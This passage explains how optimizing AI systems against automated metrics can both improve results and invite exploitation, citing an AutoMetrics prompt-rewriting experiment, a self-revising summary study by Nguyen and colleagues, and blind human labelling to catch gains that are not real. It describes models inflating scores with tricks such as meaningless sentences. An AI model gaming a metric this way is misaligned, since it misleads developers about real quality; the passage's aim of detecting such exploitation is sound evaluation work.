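Training can do more damage, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks like the meaningless sentences that inflated the scores of older verifiers. Optimizing for a metric can also improve real results. In an *AutoMetrics* experiment, a program repeatedly rewrote the prompt of an airline's customer-service assistant to raise its scores on three generated metrics. Success on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the program used the true outcome as its target. But this was a short search over prompts, and changing a model's weights creates far more ways to exploit a metric.

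Nguyen and colleagues had a language model revise summaries until its own ratings reached 4 out of 5 on every criterion or it had tried three times. For medical-paper summaries that started with a low score, the accuracy ratings rose from 3 to 4. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the program stopped once every rating reached 4 and otherwise kept the version with the highest minimum score. The human comparisons are better evidence. People preferred the revised summaries 97% of the time for coverage, 62% for accuracy and 46% for clarity, so the revisions added important content but didn't make the summaries clearer.

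After any such training, the developer should have people label a random sample of outputs from both the old and the new version, without telling them which is which. If the score has risen but people find as many errors as before, the program has probably learned to exploit flaws in the metric. But small samples can only detect large changes. At an error rate of about 30%, 100 labelled claims from each version are enough to reliably distinguish a real improvement from chance only if the difference is well over 13 percentage points.
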